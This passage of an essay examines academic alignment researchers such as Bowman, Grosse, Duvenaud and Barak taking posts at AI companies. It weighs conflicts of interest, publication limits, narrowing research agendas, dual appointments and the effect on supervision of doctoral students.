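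The objection is serious for alignment, where much of the work is judging whether a company's product is safe. An employee who helps write Anthropic's assessment of Claude may be completely honest, but Anthropic has a stake in the conclusion. Even Duvenaud held back from discussing Claude's risks while he worked there.

One argument for the moves is that critics need to understand what they are criticising. Duvenaud criticised companies' safety efforts as narrow after working on one for sixteen months, which makes his criticism more credible. This argument supports short stays followed by a return to a secure post, but it doesn't justify open-ended stays unless the company also lets outsiders check its work. Anthropic has done this to some extent by asking METR to review its sabotage risk report.

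Akcigit and colleagues worry about limits on publication, and interpret the fall in papers and the rise in patents as a shift "from open science toward proprietary innovation". The shift looks milder in alignment. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research and has an incentive to, because publishing helps it recruit and may make the whole industry safer if other companies adopt the research.

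This reply has a weakness that is hard to fix, because outsiders can count only what a company releases. A university researcher who finds a flaw in a model can decide alone whether to publish. At a company, other people have a say, and they are most likely to hold back results that would embarrass the employer or help its competitors. None of the three professors has publicly complained of this, but current employees have little reason to.

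The last objection is that the moves give companies more say over which questions researchers study. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews studies showing that AI research has concentrated on fewer tasks and methods, especially research done by companies, alone or with universities. If most senior alignment researchers work at three or four companies, their field could narrow in the same way, towards problems that arise in those companies' current models. Duvenaud's return to Toronto, to work on a problem that Anthropic's safety policy left out, is consistent with this concern.

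But university researchers do not choose their questions freely either. Open Philanthropy's 2022 round, for example, was open only to deep learning projects. A field that depends on one foundation can become as narrow as one that depends on a few companies. However, Open Philanthropy could not move a grantee to another project halfway through, as OpenAI did with Madry, and a tenured professor can continue cheap research after the grant ends.

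### Holding both posts

A dual appointment is a compromise between leaving and staying. A professor who works part time for a company can use its models, keep admitting students and return to full-time teaching without rebuilding a lab. Grosse, who still takes doctoral students, and Barak, who still teaches, are the clearest examples.

The arrangement is becoming more common in AI generally. Akcigit and colleagues found that from about 2017 a growing share of AI academics' income came from second jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues cite research suggesting that professors can keep producing high-quality work when they collaborate with industry, but this concerns the professors' own research and not their students.

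A dual appointment keeps the supervisor, though with fewer hours for each student, and it keeps the access. The strongest objection is that the professor is no longer an independent critic, because they work for the company, even if only part-time. Barak has acknowledged this drawback in his own course.

A dual appointment seems a good compromise for a lab like Grosse's, which develops methods that companies need and rarely has to judge their products. It suits research on evaluation less well, because the most useful thing an academic evaluator can offer is a judgment that the company has not paid for. Gofman and Jin have data on 70 professors who kept their university posts. A separate estimate for them would be the most useful addition to this literature, because it would help to settle how much supervision students lose when a professor holds both jobs.

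### What would have happened otherwise

Researchers usually measure how much a departure harms a lab by comparing the lab's change from before to after with the change at similar labs whose professors stayed. Miserocchi and colleagues could do this with thousands of careers. The method fails for the alignment labs because almost all of their best-known work dates from after the moves.

Bowman was already on leave when he announced the NYU group, and its main studies of 2023 and 2024 appeared while he was at Anthropic. In Toronto, Grosse and Bae finished their reinterpretation of influence functions in 2022, about when Grosse seems to have started at Anthropic. They applied it to large models there the next year. Duvenaud's list of selected papers includes no safety work from before 2023, the year he left.

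The NYU papers could therefore support either side. Supporters of the moves can say that the group did its best work with its founder away, so his absence did little harm. Critics can say that the group was relying on money he had raised and people he had recruited, and that the harm would come when both were gone. The influence-function study is ambiguous too, because it needed both Toronto's methods and Anthropic's models.

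Even the period just before a move may not show what would have happened without it, because Bowman was by then recruiting for a lab he had planned around his absence. His interests in alignment and in working at a company seem to have grown together. If Anthropic had not existed, he might have built a larger group at NYU or gone to another company.

Admissions give a firmer estimate than papers do. In 2022 Bowman expected the group to admit a couple more doctoral students in the next round. If he had admitted two himself each autumn from 2023 to 2026, he would now be supervising eight, and the first of them would finish in 2028 or 2029. Some of those eight probably found other supervisors, at NYU or elsewhere, and some would have gone on to work at Anthropic anyway.
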